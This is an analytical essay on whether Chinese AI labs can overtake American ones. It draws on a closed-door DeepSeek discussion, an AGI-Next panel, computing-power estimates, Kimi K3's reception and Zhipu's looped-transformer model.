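On 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1, Li organised a closed-door discussion of the company with dozens of researchers, investors and developers. Shixiang's staff wrote up the main points and Zhang Xiaojun published them. *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (Cosmia Nebula, 2025) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. The notes don't identify who made each point, and Zhang wrote that they represent no individual's position, so they show what people around Li were thinking but can't be quoted as his opinion.

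The participants compared AI progress to a staircase. After one laboratory has climbed a step, the others need only about a tenth of the computing power to follow, because they know what result to aim for. The first laboratory also has to run all the experiments that fail. The participants thought R1 had shown that China was three to nine months behind the United States, when outsiders had assumed two years. But they said China was still reproducing other people's solutions. They expected the difference between laboratories to depend on which could come up with the next idea as important as reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced with o1.

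### The panel's forecasts

Li ended the AGI-Next panel in January 2026 by asking how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what would have to change first.

Yao Shunyu thought the probability was quite high. Chinese companies had repeatedly copied a product and then improved on it, as with electric vehicles. He said China had plenty of electricity but needed better lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and better software for its own chips. It also needed business customers willing to pay, at home or abroad.

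Lin Junyang called it a dangerous question. Li had to press him for a number, and he said 20%, which he considered very optimistic.

Yang Qiang and Tang Jie gave no number. Yang pointed out that the internet also began in the United States, yet China later produced WeChat. He was most hopeful about consumer products, and thought companies selling to businesses could learn from Palantir, an American firm that adapts AI to each client's operations. Tang, who had warned in his keynote that the gap might be widening, acknowledged that Chinese company labs were behind in research, but he was encouraged by younger researchers who were willing to take risks.

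The panelists were partly answering different questions, since a company can have the most popular AI product without having the best model. Yao and Lin seem to disagree about the models themselves, but less than it appears from their answers. In Geopolitechs' transcript, Li asks Yao which company would most likely lead a new paradigm if one emerged by 2027, and Yao picks OpenAI. He therefore expects Chinese companies to take the lead mainly by improving methods that others discover.

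That worked for electric vehicles, where the basic technology changed slowly enough for followers to catch up and overtake. It would be harder in AI if the main method kept changing every year or two, as Li himself says it has.

### Computing power or willingness to explore

Lin estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He was just as concerned about how each side uses it. OpenAI and its rivals put a great deal of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its chips to deliver what it had promised. In a hypothetical case, if an American laboratory had 30 times the computing power of a Chinese one and spent half of it on research, while the Chinese laboratory spent a tenth, the American laboratory would have 150 times as much computing power for research (30 × 0.5 / 0.1).

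Yao thought the shortage of people willing to take risks was more important. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he said Chinese researchers prefer problems that somebody has already shown to be solvable. They can work out something as difficult as pre-training within months, but few will take on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. He also thought Chinese laboratories cared too much about leaderboards, and praised DeepSeek for asking what was right to do and what worked well in actual use. He attributed part of the difference to time, because OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

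The two explanations are hard to separate, because a shortage of chips makes risks harder to justify. If each untested idea has a 2% chance of working, a laboratory with enough chips to test ten has an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^10), while one with enough to test a hundred has an 87% chance. Researchers at the first laboratory may have good reasons to choose safe problems, and they might choose differently if they had more chips.

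DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly goes further than Lin. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) describes minutes of an investor meeting, according to which he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money has a reason to describe his company's problem as one that money can solve. DeepSeek is also a counterexample to his claim, because Yao singled it out for its judgment about research even though other Chinese laboratories were short of chips too.

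Li's closing appeal at AGI-Next mostly supports the computing side. In ChinaTalk's version, he asked for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry, so that young researchers could use GPUs (the chips that train models) for three to five years. He hoped China would then have three to five researchers of its own like Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Geopolitechs' version adds a request for patience. The appeal also partly supports Yao's view, because Li wanted the chips to go to young people with years to experiment, while Lin's team could easily have used them up on deliveries.

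Even if investors had responded at once, researchers who need three to five years would finish around the end of the period Li had asked about. Li also had a professional interest in the appeal as an investor in AI companies.

Tang said exploration could also happen at universities. When he returned to Tsinghua a couple of years earlier, many professors had no GPUs while companies had tens of thousands. He thought the gap had since shrunk from about a thousandfold to tenfold, and that academics were now doing serious work on model architecture and continual learning.

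### Whether scarcity makes laboratories efficient

Lin saw one advantage in having less money. Poor laboratories have to design their algorithms and computing systems to work well together, he said, while rich ones waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, for example, said at AGI-Next that his team had doubled what a model learns from each token of text by using Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The team also had to fix the instability that appeared when it trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Keller Jordan and other researchers in the United States had introduced Muon in 2024, so Moonshot's contribution was to make it work at a much larger scale.

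Doubling efficiency is valuable, but it only reduces a twentyfold shortage of computing power to a tenfold one. The advantage also may not last, because, as participants in Li's DeepSeek discussion pointed out, closed laboratories can adopt whatever an open one publishes and cut their own costs. The participants also thought a team needs a minimum amount of computing power, since with only a hundred GPUs each experiment takes so long that the team will probably get nowhere.

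According to the DeepSeek minutes, the company believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and has about a twentieth of their computing power. If the leading companies' computing power grew tenfold a year, as Li said, then about 16 months ago (log₁₀(20) ≈ 1.3 years) they had a twentieth of what they have now. By this rough estimate, DeepSeek would be about where the American companies were when they had the same resources, and scarcity would have given it very little advantage.

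The result depends heavily on Li's figure of tenfold annual growth in computing power, which he gave in passing. If the growth is only threefold, the American companies had a twentieth as much computing power 2.7 years earlier, which would mean that DeepSeek has made up more than a year through efficiency and by learning from others.

Better Chinese chips would reduce the shortage directly. According to the minutes, Huawei's newest AI system is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and the main problem is making enough of them. This fits Yao's emphasis on lithography.

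Lin hoped that Chinese companies might one day design a model and its chip together, and described how Alibaba had missed a chance to do so. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether, in three years, models would still be transformers, the standard design for language models, because a new chip takes about that long to produce. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still work there. Models were still transformers three years later, and he regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

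### Kimi K3 and the gap in released models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the reaction resembled the one to DeepSeek eighteen months earlier. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation platform Arena, said it "may be the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). K3 led Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website or program that users see. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an overreaction but agreed that K3 threatened the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

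Moonshot's K3 was the most expensive Chinese model so far, at about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that its successor, K3.1 Pro, costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot was apparently confident enough to stop undercutting OpenAI.

On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3.1 Pro is roughly level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, and those two models are no longer the strongest American ones. Still, China's best open models are now close enough to the American ones that many customers could reasonably choose between them on price.

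Estimates of the gap vary widely. Kai-Fu Lee told 网易 that it had shrunk to three months when DeepSeek released R1, had perhaps grown to twelve after Google's Gemini moved ahead, and averaged about six. Less than a week after K3 came out, the press reported that DeepSeek estimated its own lag at 12 to 18 months.

These figures are hard to compare because a lag in months depends on the test and outsiders can measure only what companies release. Tang's warning was partly about this. American companies keep most of their models closed, so success among open models is weak evidence of how close a developer is to the best American work. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. If progress speeds up, models improve more in six months than they did before, so a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in what its models can do.

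How Chinese companies keep up is also in dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of illicit *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and Beijing calls such accusations groundless. The participants in Li's discussion considered distillation useful in the short term but thought it could not produce a model better than the strongest one available. If Moonshot does rely on distillation, some of its speed depends on American companies staying ahead. American companies also build on Chinese models. The maker of Cursor has acknowledged that it built one of its main products on Moonshot's K2.5.

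### Being first with a new method

Li expected Chinese model companies to explore more once they had caught up. At AGI-Next he said they had given exploration less priority because they were chasing general ability, and that after catching up, Zhipu and Qwen might have their own "Claude moments" and "memory moments" in 2026. By "Claude moments" he presumably meant successes with programmers like Anthropic's. Zhipu came close with the commercial success of GLM-5.2, though it used a method other companies had already proved. According to O'Brien, developers around the world use the model widely and say it works almost as well as the top American models for less money.

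Chinese laboratories do work on new methods. China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports that Yang Zhilin was looking for ways to overhaul the core architecture of large models, after Elon Musk praised Moonshot's "attention residuals", which change how information passes between a model's layers.

In November 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.4, its first model to use a *looped transformer*. An ordinary transformer passes text through each of its layers once. A looped one passes it through the same group of layers several times, so a model can run ten layers four times in place of forty separate layers and store the weights of only ten. This saves memory, but the model still does forty layers' worth of calculation, so looping doesn't solve a shortage of computing power.

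Thinking Machines, one of the American laboratories Li had named as betting on the next paradigm, had released its own looped model on 20 November. According to Willison (2026), the two releases came within a week of each other. Zhipu can't have copied that release, because training a large model takes much longer than a week. The idea wasn't new to either company, since in 2018 Google researchers had published a transformer that reused its layers.

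GLM-5.4 is therefore evidence that a Chinese laboratory can adopt an unproven design as early as an American laboratory can. It is a much smaller step than o1, which changed what other laboratories worked on. If a Chinese laboratory got continual learning to work first, that would be much stronger evidence against Yao's bet on OpenAI.
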